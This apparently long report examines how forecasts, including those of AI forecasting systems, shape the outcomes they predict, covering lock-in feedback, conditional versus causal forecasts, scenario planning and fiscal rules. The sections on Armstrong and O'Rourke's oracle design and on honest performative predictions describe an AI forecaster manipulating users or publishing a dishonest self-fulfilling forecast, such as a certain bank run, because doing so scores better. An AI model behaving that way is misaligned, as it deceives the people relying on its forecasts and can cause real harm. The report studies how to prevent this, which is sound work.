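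This is weak evidence that AI errors don't sway people. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also ended about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT and none of the three models existed. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and a few of them copying an AI system would hardly change the site's combined forecast. A busy official with no forecasting record might be much easier to sway.

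People may instead have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus and the three models tended to overestimate the same subjects, technology above all, and Spiro concludes that the models learned these errors from human writing. The comparison covers only five subjects, so this conclusion is tentative. If it is right, an official who asks an AI system for a second opinion may get back a mistake that she and her colleagues already make.

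### Feedback between AI systems and their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a slower process, in which an AI system learns from its users, advises them and then learns from them again. It uses "lock-in" to mean that a belief has become dominant and hard to dislodge. This differs from closing off alternatives by acting on a forecast, but a government whose advisers all held the same belief might well neglect the alternatives.

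In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity, which could be a country's long-run growth rate. Each person keeps collecting imperfect evidence. The AI system combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, even though it includes their own estimate, and so counts that estimate twice. The AI system then learns from the double-counted estimate and passes it on to everyone.

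Whether the group reaches the truth depends on how many people there are and how much they and the AI system trust each other. Suppose there are N − 1 people, λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives each person's view, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI system's view, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Each trip from the people to the AI system and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Everyone eventually reaches the right answer if this number is 1 or less, but if it is more than 1, the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

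This is because the weight of old evidence then grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. At 1.1, the oldest evidence carries about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips, and any accidental error in it outweighs everything learned since. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

Real groups have defences that the model omits. Qiu and colleagues mention that people check facts, that AI systems have sources other than their users, and that trust tends to fall as groups grow. Forecasting has a further defence when the event is due soon, in three months for example, because the outcome will show whether the forecast was wrong. That defence fails when the forecast helped to produce the outcome, which will then seem to confirm it.

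Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that each of them consulted. In one run, the opinions began in two camps and had bunched tightly together after 200 rounds. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because 100 copies of one model are more alike than 100 people.

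Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence is a collection of chatbot conversations. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. In other cases it rose over time, which they think may reflect people finding more uses for the models. A new version might also attract different users, or the same users with different tasks. This evidence doesn't concern forecasts directly, so it supports the general idea of a feedback loop but doesn't show that one affects what governments expect.

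### From an AI forecast to a public decision

None of these researchers or forecasting organisations describes a case in which a language model's forecast shaped a public decision and then came true because of it. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because AI systems first matched top forecasters in 2026, most public decisions take years to play out, and private questions to a chatbot rarely leave a public record. A July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post expressed only a hope that parts of government would seek AI forecasters' advice. Officials mostly want to know what a policy would change, and Alexander reports that AI systems did worse on such conditional questions when researchers tested them about a year ago.

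The same blog post gives an example of how a case might begin. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch gave a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that had recently put much of its money and effort into getting such a treaty. If its donors had believed the figures and withdrawn, the treaty would have become less likely.

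Alexander did not give up, reasoning that AI forecasters don't do well on questions this unusual. Other supporters may have concluded otherwise. If the two countries never sign a treaty, both forecasters will get almost perfect scores on the question, whether or not their forecasts discouraged anyone.

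## Forecasts designed to allow for their own influence

A donor to the campaign for an AI treaty needs to know how much her money would change the treaty's chances. A forecast that the treaty has a 1% chance is little help with that. Forecasters and computer scientists have designed several kinds of forecast that account for such influence.

### One forecast for each option

The simplest design gives a separate forecast for each thing a government might do. In the earlier example of regions that got money only if they looked promising, a forecaster could publish an 80% chance of success with funding and a 30% chance without it. The government's decision doesn't make either forecast wrong, and the minister can see how much funding would improve a region's chances.

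This works only if the forecasts estimate the effect of the decision, and many such forecasts estimate something else. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some event occurs, whatever caused the event. A causal forecast gives the probability of the outcome if someone imposed a policy and everything that does not depend on the policy stayed the same.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred towns each have a railway line. The main employer is failing in half of them, and the railway company closes most of the lines there because few people still travel.

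| Main employer | Towns | Lines closed | Chance of decline if the line closes | Chance of decline if it stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 50 | 40 | 80% | 70% |
| Healthy | 50 | 5 | 30% | 20% |

Closing the line raises the chance of decline by ten points in both kinds of town. But about 74% of the 45 towns that lose their line will decline, compared with 29% of the 55 that keep it. A forecaster who gave these figures as conditional forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. A minister who treated the 45-point gap as the effect of closure would overestimate that effect more than fourfold, because most of the gap exists because the company tended to close lines in towns that were already more likely to decline.

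The same confusion can make a helpful policy look harmful. If a government sends rescue money mainly to towns in trouble, those towns will often do worse than the others. Any policy that governments adopt only in emergencies will look bad in a conditional forecast, so an official who compares options using such forecasts will tend to leave things as they are.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model estimated 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems, and 8% if it did not. It put the chance of such a law at only 1.5%, and reasoned that the law would pass only after a shock, which would probably cause damage itself. This was a sensible answer to the question, but a legislator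 could easily take it to mean that the law would make a disaster about eight times as likely.

The gap between two conditional forecasts can also understate the condition's effect. Suppose aid raises a struggling town's chance of growth from 30% to 50%, and healthier towns, which get no aid, have a 50% chance anyway. The forecasts with and without aid will both be 50%, although the aid adds twenty points. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for customers, is therefore wrong to say that two nearly identical forecasts mean the condition has no bearing on the outcome.

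### Separating a policy's effect from the reasons for it

Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a way to build a causal forecast out of conditional ones. The forecaster lists other things that could affect both the policy and the outcome, makes a forecast for every combination of them, and compares combinations that differ only in the policy. In the railway example, the only other factor needed is the state of the employer. Comparing towns whose employers are in the same state gives the true effect of ten percentage points, and averaging over all the towns gives a 55% chance of decline if every line closed and 45% if every line stayed open. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people, but an AI forecaster only needs more computing to handle them.

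The list has to be right, though. If the forecaster leaves out a reason for closure that also harms the town, the bias returns. If she holds constant something that closure changes, such as the number of shops, she removes part of the effect she wants to measure. Many combinations will have no past examples, so she has to guess. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works.

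FutureSearch uses a less formal method for what it calls decision forecasts. It tells its AI system to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome under each alternative, including how other people would react. It says the method works when one identifiable person is deciding, that person supplies the background, and the decision is near and hard to reverse. Grants fit these conditions well, and the company offers the method to grantmakers choosing between no, partial and full funding. In its guide, the company tells customers to use decision forecasts instead of conditional ones if they control the condition.

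The evidence for this method is thin. FutureSearch judged it by reading the AI system's reasoning, and concedes that the method did not fix the pause law example. Few government decisions meet the method's conditions. At Hamsterley Colliery, two councils, an inspector and a minister took part in the decision about the 50 houses, and the question kept coming up for years.

### Testing AI systems on policy questions

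FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell conditional forecasts, but the best AI systems' success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reported that AI systems did poorly on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test in about late 2025. He gives no figures, but the systems apparently did not fully understand what such questions mean. In November 2026 the researchers he spoke to still thought AI systems were worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters, and they expected gradual improvement.

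Causal questions are hard to test because a government either closes a line or keeps it, and nobody sees what the other choice would have led to. The institute therefore turned to Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and continue playing. In 2017, the American intelligence research agency IARPA had proposed a similar test for forecasters.

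Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, edited saved games by switching one civilisation to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They report that all nine models were slightly more accurate on average when the question included the change. A check on Claude Opus 4.5 suggested that it was responding to the change itself, since conditional wording with no real change left its accuracy about the same. They call these tests demonstrations, and the game's civilisations follow fixed rules, unlike governments and voters.

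A larger version followed in November. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight Freeciv games and played each one forward 1,000 times, so they knew how often every event happened. They gave 24 models a report on each game and asked for forecasts, then revealed one true fact about what happened next and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the second forecasts were no better than the first.

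The models' forecasts typically missed the true chance by about 34 percentage points (root-mean-square error). No model beat a crude rule that ignored the new fact and used the event's frequency in other games, which missed by about 25 points. Most of the models' error came from misjudging the game before the new fact came out. A forecaster who knew the true chance at that point, and then ignored the fact, would have missed by only 12 points.

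The same researchers also simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people. They told the models that a vaccine would reach 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21, and asked how many people would catch the disease after that. All 23 models in this comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models did better. But the researchers had picked the coverage themselves, so it gave no information about the state of the epidemic. A real health ministry vaccinates people because cases are rising. That complication is what makes the railway figures misleading, and this test left it out.

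### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the forecast

Even a correct causal forecast can alter events once people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the forecaster's incentive to use that influence. They worried that a very capable oracle, their term for an AI system that only answers questions, would choose answers that manipulated its users, so they wanted a reward that it could not increase by manipulating them.

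In their design, a small share of answers, chosen at random, stay hidden. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores each hidden answer with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. People read all the other answers, and the oracle earns nothing for those, however accurate they are. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the forecast, F is the outcome, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer cannot affect anything, so the oracle earns most by reporting what it would expect to happen if nobody read its answer. It does not know in advance which answers will stay hidden, so people get the same forecast.

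Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When they published a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, it forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, and publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The correct published forecast was 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

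Policymakers have to deal with what happens after people read the forecast. In the earlier election example, this design would publish 60%, the candidate's share without a forecast, and she would then get 55%. The regions example shows a worse problem. If the government funds nobody unless a forecast persuades it to, the oracle will forecast a 30% chance of success. The government will then refuse the money, and 30% of the regions will succeed. The oracle had no incentive to cause this result, but its forecast still fulfilled itself and preserved the status quo.

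The design also needs many cases. If 1% of forecasts stay hidden, a ministry that publishes one growth forecast a year will score about one a century. A probation service that assesses 1,300 people a day would hide 13 a day, enough to learn from. Someone must also be able to check the outcomes in the hidden cases. A forecast of whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors sometimes give the treatment without having read the forecast. Finally, the operators must not ask a second AI system the same question whenever the first system's answer stays hidden, or the first system would be forecasting what happens when people read the second system's answer.

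Hiding this year's forecast also does not undo the effects of earlier ones. If officials demolished houses because of an earlier forecast, the oracle now forecasts a world without those houses.

### When accuracy rewards honesty

If people read every forecast, a forecaster paid for accuracy may gain by publishing one that changes the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out when such a forecaster would still report honestly. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster would believe after publishing it. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest.

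This is because, as the biased coin illustrated, a slight misstatement adds almost nothing to the expected error and can make the outcome more predictable. The one exception is a correct forecast of exactly 50%, and even then honesty minimizes the expected error only if the forecast has a weak influence. For instance, if each percentage point above 50% in the forecast raises the chance of the event by 0.6 points, an honest forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected squared error of 0.20.

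For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most half the forecast's influence on that chance. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the chance by at most 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast will be wrong by at most ten percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and random responses, and found that errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

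One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the response they assume, only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are honest, meaning that each matches the chance of a run after readers react to it. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. A dishonest forecast of 100% would make a run 94.6% likely, and its expected squared error of about 0.054 is the lowest of any forecast. If the newspaper trained its system to minimise the error of its published forecasts, the system would learn to forecast a run with certainty.

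Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, some rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But their rewards for accuracy vary enormously, so an expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that comes this close to honesty has this defect, and that no rule can come this close for three or more outcomes. When several forecasts would be honest, these rules also favour either the highest or the lowest.

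Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that asking for a forecast of each option doesn't solve the problem. For example, plan A might have a 50% chance of success and plan B 10%, and the government might adopt the plan with the higher forecast and score the expert only on that plan. If she is honest, the government adopts plan A and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she instead forecasts 5% for plan A and 10% for plan B, the government adopts plan B and her expected squared error falls to 0.09. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the government could improve the expert's incentives by sometimes choosing a plan at random.

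A more practical way to remove the incentive is to train the forecaster on outcomes that are already settled, so that it isn't rewarded for changes its new forecasts will cause. The repeated retraining in the earlier examples works this way, and when it stabilizes, the result is an honest forecast. An AI system trained only on past questions also lacks the incentive, because its answers can't change outcomes that have already happened. But the starting point then determines which honest forecast the system reaches, as it did for the regions. This training prevents manipulation, but it doesn't get a government out of lock-in.

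### Choosing a goal after making the forecast

The regions can move from 30% to 80% only if somebody wants them to succeed. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) separates forecasting outcomes accurately from steering people towards better ones. The two goals conflict when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then gives help that keeps the student enrolled, because the prediction then looks wrong.

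One proposed solution is a single model that estimates the chance of an outcome for each kind of person under each available decision. A decision-maker then supplies a goal, and a simple calculation finds the decision that serves it best. People with opposite goals can use the same model, because estimates of what each decision would do are useful whatever the goal.

Kim and Perdomo use an abstract example that can be applied to a school. One kind of pupil has a 70% chance of graduating with tutoring and a 30% chance with mentoring, and for the other kind the figures are reversed. If the two kinds are equally common and the school assigns help at random, half the tutored pupils and half the mentored pupils graduate. A simple statistical model that adds one effect for the kind of pupil and another for the kind of help would therefore predict 50% for everybody. Kim and Perdomo's method compares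 the model's predictions with the real results of various decision rules and corrects the model where they differ. They prove that this produces a fairly simple model whose recommendations do nearly as well as the best of those rules, for every goal on a given list, even if the real causes are very complicated.

The choice between a good outcome and a bad one therefore no longer has to be based on accuracy, as it was when unfunded regions had only a 5% chance of success. With Kim and Perdomo's model, a minister who wanted the most successes would get a recommendation to fund the regions. She could also try out several goals without collecting new data.

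The minister chooses the goal, but other people have already limited the choice. Someone decided which outcome to record, and a model that predicts graduation is little use to a minister who cares about what pupils learned. The designers also list the possible goals and decision rules in advance, and the guarantee covers only those. The choice of goal is political but could easily be hidden in a software setting, so a government that used such a model would need to publish the goal along with the recommendations. That would at least keep the goal separate from the forecast, and critics could object to one without disputing the other.

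The method has demanding requirements. It needs data in which people were randomly assigned to different kinds of help. It also assumes that each person's result depends only on their own treatment and that the decisions don't change who is in the population. If an employment office trained everybody, the trainees might compete for the same jobs, which the model would not have predicted.

### Learning how much a forecast changes

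Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show why an agency's records cannot reveal a forecast's influence when a fixed formula computes the forecast from facts about a person. Suppose a pupil's exam mark is half her attendance score plus half the mark her teacher expects. The teacher expects the mark that her software forecasts, and the software always forecasts a mark equal to the attendance score. Every pupil's mark then equals her attendance score, just as it would if attendance determined the whole mark and the forecast had no effect. Collecting more records won't help, because pupils with the same attendance always get the same forecast.

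Random variation in the forecasts makes it possible to separate their influence from that of the facts they are based on. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that two other features of a forecasting system can also make this possible, if some assumptions hold. The first is a small set of labels, such as high and low risk. If attendance affects marks smoothly, a sudden jump in marks where the label changes must come from the label. This jump measures the label's effect only near the cut-off, unless the effect is the same for everyone. The second is a forecasting formula more complicated than the direct effect of the facts. If attendance affects marks in a straight line but the formula is curved, any curve in the marks must come from the forecast. This reasoning fails if the direct effect is also curved.

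They tested these ideas on American census records, to which they added a simulated influence of forecasts on outcomes. They trained a model to predict outcomes from both the facts and the old forecasts, then used it to predict what would happen under a new forecasting rule. When none of the three features was present, adding the old forecasts made the predictions worse. When any one was present, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the new rule, and even a little randomness was enough. With fewer records, the errors grew as the new rule differed more from the old one, so they advise changing rules gradually. The test shows that the method can recover an influence, but it doesn't measure how large real influences are.

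All of this requires a record of each forecast beside the outcome, which Austria's employment service no longer has.

### What random comparison costs

The way an agency introduces chance affects what it learns and whom it might harm. If it adds random noise to a person's score, an official may act on a number that the agency knows is slightly wrong. If it withholds some scores, it misleads nobody, but it learns only whether having a score matters. If it assigns the help itself by lottery, as in the example of the 100 training places, it learns what the help achieves, which is the most useful thing to know for most policies, and it doesn't have to give anyone a false forecast.

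Some decisions are hard to randomise. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender would have to set interest rates at random to learn how they affect defaults, but regulation prohibits this. Few people would accept a lottery for prison sentences or life-saving treatment. An agency can limit the harm by randomising only cases near a cut-off score, where staff would often disagree, but it then learns little about the people with the lowest scores.

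Detecting small effects also requires large groups. If 20% of low-scoring job-seekers find work, an office needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. To detect a rise to 21%, it needs more than 25,000 in each. A national employment service could enrol that many people, but a single town could not.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a cheaper version for choosing research projects. The funder supports the project that the AI system recommends and another picked at random from the list, then rewards the system according to how much better its choice did. The funder learns little from one pair of projects, but over many rounds it learns whether the advice is useful. It also keeps supporting some projects that the forecast would have excluded. The drawback is that the funder spends money on projects that nobody thought were the best, which is tolerable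 for small grants but much less so for railway lines.

Comparison groups don't capture effects that spread from one person to another. For example, if half a bank's depositors read that a run is coming, the other half will soon hear about it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing one person's forecast may have a different effect from changing the forecasting rule for everyone.

### Which routes to lock-in the designs address

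The designs deal unequally with the three routes from a forecast to its outcome: official action, changed expectations and hardwiring.

| Design | Officials act on the forecast | People change their expectations | Hardwiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | Show several options, but may mistake the reasons for a policy for its effect | No help | Same weakness, with no official to notice it |
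| Causal forecasts | Show what each option would change | Help only if they include the effect of publication | Help if the rule compares options |
| Forecasts of the unread world | Stop the forecaster steering, but may entrench the default | Wrong once people react | May entrench the default |
| Training on settled outcomes | Stops steering, but keeps the forecast that history led to | Same | Same |
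| Goal chosen after the forecast | Lets officials aim for the outcome they want | Not covered if people affect one another | Makes the rule serve a stated goal |
| Random comparison group | Measures the effect and keeps some alternatives in use | Fails if the news spreads | Works well near a threshold |

Improving the forecast helps least with hardwiring, where a law ties a decision directly to the forecast. If a law denies money to any region with a forecast below 0.5, a region at 0.49 is denied it whatever method produced the number. A causal forecast would help only if legislators rewrote the law to base funding on how much difference the money would make.

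All of these designs depend on being used early enough. Once officials had cleared most of Witton Park, a careful causal forecast might well have shown that new investment would achieve little there, because so few houses were left. The forecast would have been correct because of the clearance policy, and it would have supported that same policy. Planners who prepare for several scenarios instead of relying on one forecast are trying to preserve options such as investment before it is too late.

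## Rules and planning methods that weaken the hold of a single forecast

### What waiting a year is worth

A government with only one forecast can avoid being locked into it by delaying actions it cannot undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows how to value this delay, using the example of wild land that nobody can restore once it is developed. If people will know more about the land's value in a few years, leaving it alone is worth more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies, because the owner can still act on what she learns. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

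Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that passengers will return to a rural railway line. Closing the line saves £10 million, but the area loses £30 million if the passengers would have returned. On average, closure is worth £1 million (10 − 0.3 × 30), compared with zero for keeping the line for good. A minister who had to choose today would close it.

Now suppose she can wait a year, at a cost of £2 million, and will know by then whether passengers are returning. There is a 70% chance that they are not, in which case she closes the line and saves £10 million. Otherwise she keeps it open. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = £5 million, compared with £1 million for closing at once. If she waited and learned nothing, she would lose £1 million, because the delay would cost £2 million and the decision would still be worth only £1 million. The information is therefore worth £6 million.

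The minister also needs a less precise forecast than before. With these costs, waiting is better than closing the line at once if the chance of recovery is above 10%, and better than keeping it for good if the chance is below 80%. Even a very rough forecast can therefore lead to the right choice. But a forecaster who gave too much weight to present conditions and put the chance of recovery at 5% would again make closure look like the better choice.

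If an official closes a railway line because a forecast predicts few passengers, nobody can count the passengers who would have returned, so the forecast cannot be proved wrong. Reversing a closure is possible but expensive. British Rail closed the line from Edinburgh to Carlisle in 1969, and Scotland reopened 30 miles of it in 2015 for about £294 million. People in the area used the reopened railway in 2015, but nobody can tell from that how many would have used one in 1975.

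Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. On the railway it arrives only if the line stays open, which strengthens the argument for delaying closure. For the regions that got money only if they looked promising, delay would just prolong the status quo, because the government can't learn what funding does without funding some of them. A small trial is the way to keep options open there.

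Delaying a decision can also influence the outcome. If the minister announces that the line has a year to prove itself, some commuters will buy cars and some families will decide against moving to the area. The passenger count at the end of the year will then partly reflect her announcement.

### Planning for several futures

The railway calculation still needs at least a rough probability. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at the American research organisation RAND, begins with the plans instead. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, often thousands of them in a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They often measure a plan by its regret, the gap between what it achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future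 would have achieved.

| Decision | Worth if passengers stay away (£m) | Worth if passengers return (£m) | Largest regret (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 10 | −20 | 20 |
| Keep the line for good | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 8 | −2 | 2 |

In the futures tested, waiting is never the best choice with hindsight, but it is always close to the best. An official can see that without deciding how likely the passengers are to return. The result still depends on judgments about likelihood, though, because the analysts chose which futures to test. If they had included one in which the track collapses during the extra year, waiting would look much worse.

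Adaptive pathways add a timetable, in which planners set out a sequence of possible actions, the measurements that would trigger a move from one to the next, and the latest date at which each option remains open. The standard example is the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary from flooding, which the government adopted in 2012. The agency prepared for a range of sea levels rather than one forecast. It planned for a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, checked that its options could cope with up to 2.7 metres, set aside land for new defences, and committed to regular reviews of the evidence.

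The reviews have changed the plan. In 2023 the agency brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and set 2040 as the deadline for choosing what should replace or supplement the barrier. This is good evidence that a public body can stick to such a method for a decade and act on it. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for forecasts about people, because sea levels do not change in response to the plan.

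Triggers are harder to choose when decisions based on a forecast can change the thing being measured. Suppose the transport ministry promises to close a railway line if it carries fewer than 500 passengers a day. If the operator expects low demand and cuts evening trains to save money, the cuts will push the count below 500 and trigger the closure. A better trigger would be something the operator can hardly influence, such as the number of homes with planning permission near the stations.

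Scenario planning drops the calculation and asks officials to think through a handful of contrasting stories. The UK's main set for AI is in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June. It has five:

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows | Little adoption, and most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows | Significant adoption, considerable job losses, and harms that are hard to contain |
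| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with profits going mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, and severe risks from AI systems that do not act as intended |

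For the original set, in 2023, the office chose five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. It took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It then removed the implausible ones and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. The 2026 set keeps this framework and adds job losses as a separate sixth factor.

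The office gives no likelihoods, so a department cannot plan for the most probable scenario and ignore the others. It also cannot tell how much to spend preparing for each one. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test different policies against them. Readers must remember this omission for the scenarios to be useful, just as they must remember that Armstrong and O'Rourke's forecasts describe a world in which nobody reads the forecast. An official who forgot might take the job losses in the Transformation Economy scenario as certain whatever ministers do.

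A set of scenarios also weakens the hold of only the assumptions it varies. The office expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated and describes global competition led by the United States and China as likely to continue. It may be right, but a department that used only these five scenarios would get little practice in imagining a less concentrated market or a different pattern of competition.

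Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that governments write plans for the early arrival of artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also want governments to set concrete triggers for rethinking the plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of RAND's researchers, so the report is also an example of AI advice that does not favour a single forecast.

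Their trigger may soon be reached. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task an AI system could complete with about 50% success rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. METR, the organisation behind these measurements, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about six more months. With so little time left, the trigger is useful only if somebody has already decided how to respond.

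### Taking credit ratings out of the rules

Planning methods leave officials free to ignore them, so governments have also tried changing the rules that tie decisions to forecasts. They went furthest with credit ratings, after the financial crisis of 2008. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial regulators of the largest economies, published *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010; CRA means credit rating agency). Regulators were to remove ratings from their laws and rules, and banks and investors were to assess risk for themselves. In announcing the principles, the FSB (2010) argued that the official approval implied by such rules had also weakened investors' own ability to judge borrowers. If that is right, writing a forecast into rules makes it more powerful partly because fewer people are able to contradict it.

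In the United States, Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, had already required every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its rules with another standard. The EU followed in 2013 with a regulation that forbids banks, insurers and funds to rely solely or mechanically on ratings. The regulation also required the European Commission to look for alternatives so that EU law could drop references to ratings by 2020.

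The FSB (2014) reported good progress in removing references to credit ratings from laws and regulations, but found that authorities were struggling to identify alternatives. Central Banking's *FSB issues peer review on 'uneven' progress to end credit ratings reliance* reported the FSB's warning that countries could replace mechanical reliance on agencies with "mechanistic reliance on a very limited number of alternative measures". For example, American capital rules for banks that lend to foreign governments no longer refer to Moody's or S&P, but they do refer to a country risk score that the OECD compiles for export credits.

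Europe kept more of its ratings-based rules than the United States did. The European Commission's *Alternative tools to external credit ratings* (2016) examined possible substitutes, but EU rules still use ratings to set how much capital many banks must hold. Neither the American nor the European reform changed private contracts, so a fund whose own rules forbid junk bonds must still sell a bond that is downgraded to junk.

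The pandemic tested the reforms in spring 2020, when rating agencies were about to downgrade many companies at once. The US Federal Reserve offered to buy the bonds of large companies, using credit ratings to decide which companies qualified, ten years after Congress had told federal agencies to stop relying on them. But it used the ratings from 22 March, so a company downgraded to the upper grades of junk after that date could still get help. The European Central Bank did something similar for the bonds that banks offer as security for loans. Fixing the date kept ratings in the rules but stopped new downgrades from immediately ending support. This works only for a short time, because the ratings soon go out of date.

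Taking ratings out of a rule can also remove a safeguard. In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set the capital that insurers must hold against mortgage bonds, and hired a private firm to estimate the losses instead. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep mortgage bonds after a downgrade than other downgraded assets. The change reduced the pressure to sell, but it also removed the buffer against unexpected losses, and insurers went on to buy more of the riskier new mortgage bonds.

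### The EU's fiscal rules since 2024

The 2024 reform of the EU's fiscal rules dealt with a different forecast, the estimate of potential output, whose revisions may have prolonged austerity after 2008. Each government now agrees a four- or five-year plan that limits the growth of its spending, instead of aiming at a yearly target for its structural balance. The limit excludes interest payments, any rise in unemployment benefits caused by a slump, and spending paid for by new taxes. If tax revenue falls in a recession, the government doesn't have to cut spending to make up for it.

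This breaks the loop that Fatás described at the point where it did the most damage. The Commission sets the spending path at the start and normally keeps it unchanged until the plan ends, so a downward revision to the forecast in the second year does not lead to a second round of cuts in the third.

The first estimate still matters a great deal. The Commission calculates each year's permitted growth in spending as potential growth, plus inflation, minus the required tightening divided by spending's share of GDP. Suppose a country spends 45% of GDP, has inflation of 2% and must tighten by 0.45% of GDP a year. If the Commission estimates potential growth at 1.2%, spending may grow by 1.2 + 2 − 1 = 2.2% a year. If it estimates 0.7%, spending may grow by only 1.7%. After four years, the lower estimate leaves spending about 2% lower, a difference of 0.9% of GDP. If 1.2% was the right figure,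 that difference is unintended tightening.

Growth projections also affect the calculation through debt. The tightening must put debt on a plausible downward path, or keep it below 60% of GDP, for ten years after the plan, and a lower growth forecast makes debt look harder to reduce. A pessimistic estimate by the Commission therefore affects both the size of the tightening and the spending limit. Governments may propose different assumptions if they can justify them with data, and may extend the adjustment from four years to seven in return for reforms and investment. A country whose actual deficit exceeds 3% of GDP can still face a separate procedure that requires faster cuts.

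The reform has yet to go through a deep recession, so its main advantage is untested. A mistaken first forecast would bind the government for four or five years, whereas the old rules might have corrected it sooner, if only by accident.

### Roads built for forecast traffic

British road planning provides a long record of a government moving away from treating forecasts as instructions. In 1989 the Department of Transport forecast that traffic in Great Britain would grow by 83% to 142% by 2025. The same year, the government announced a much larger road programme, based on estimating future traffic and building enough road to carry it, an approach critics called "predict and provide".

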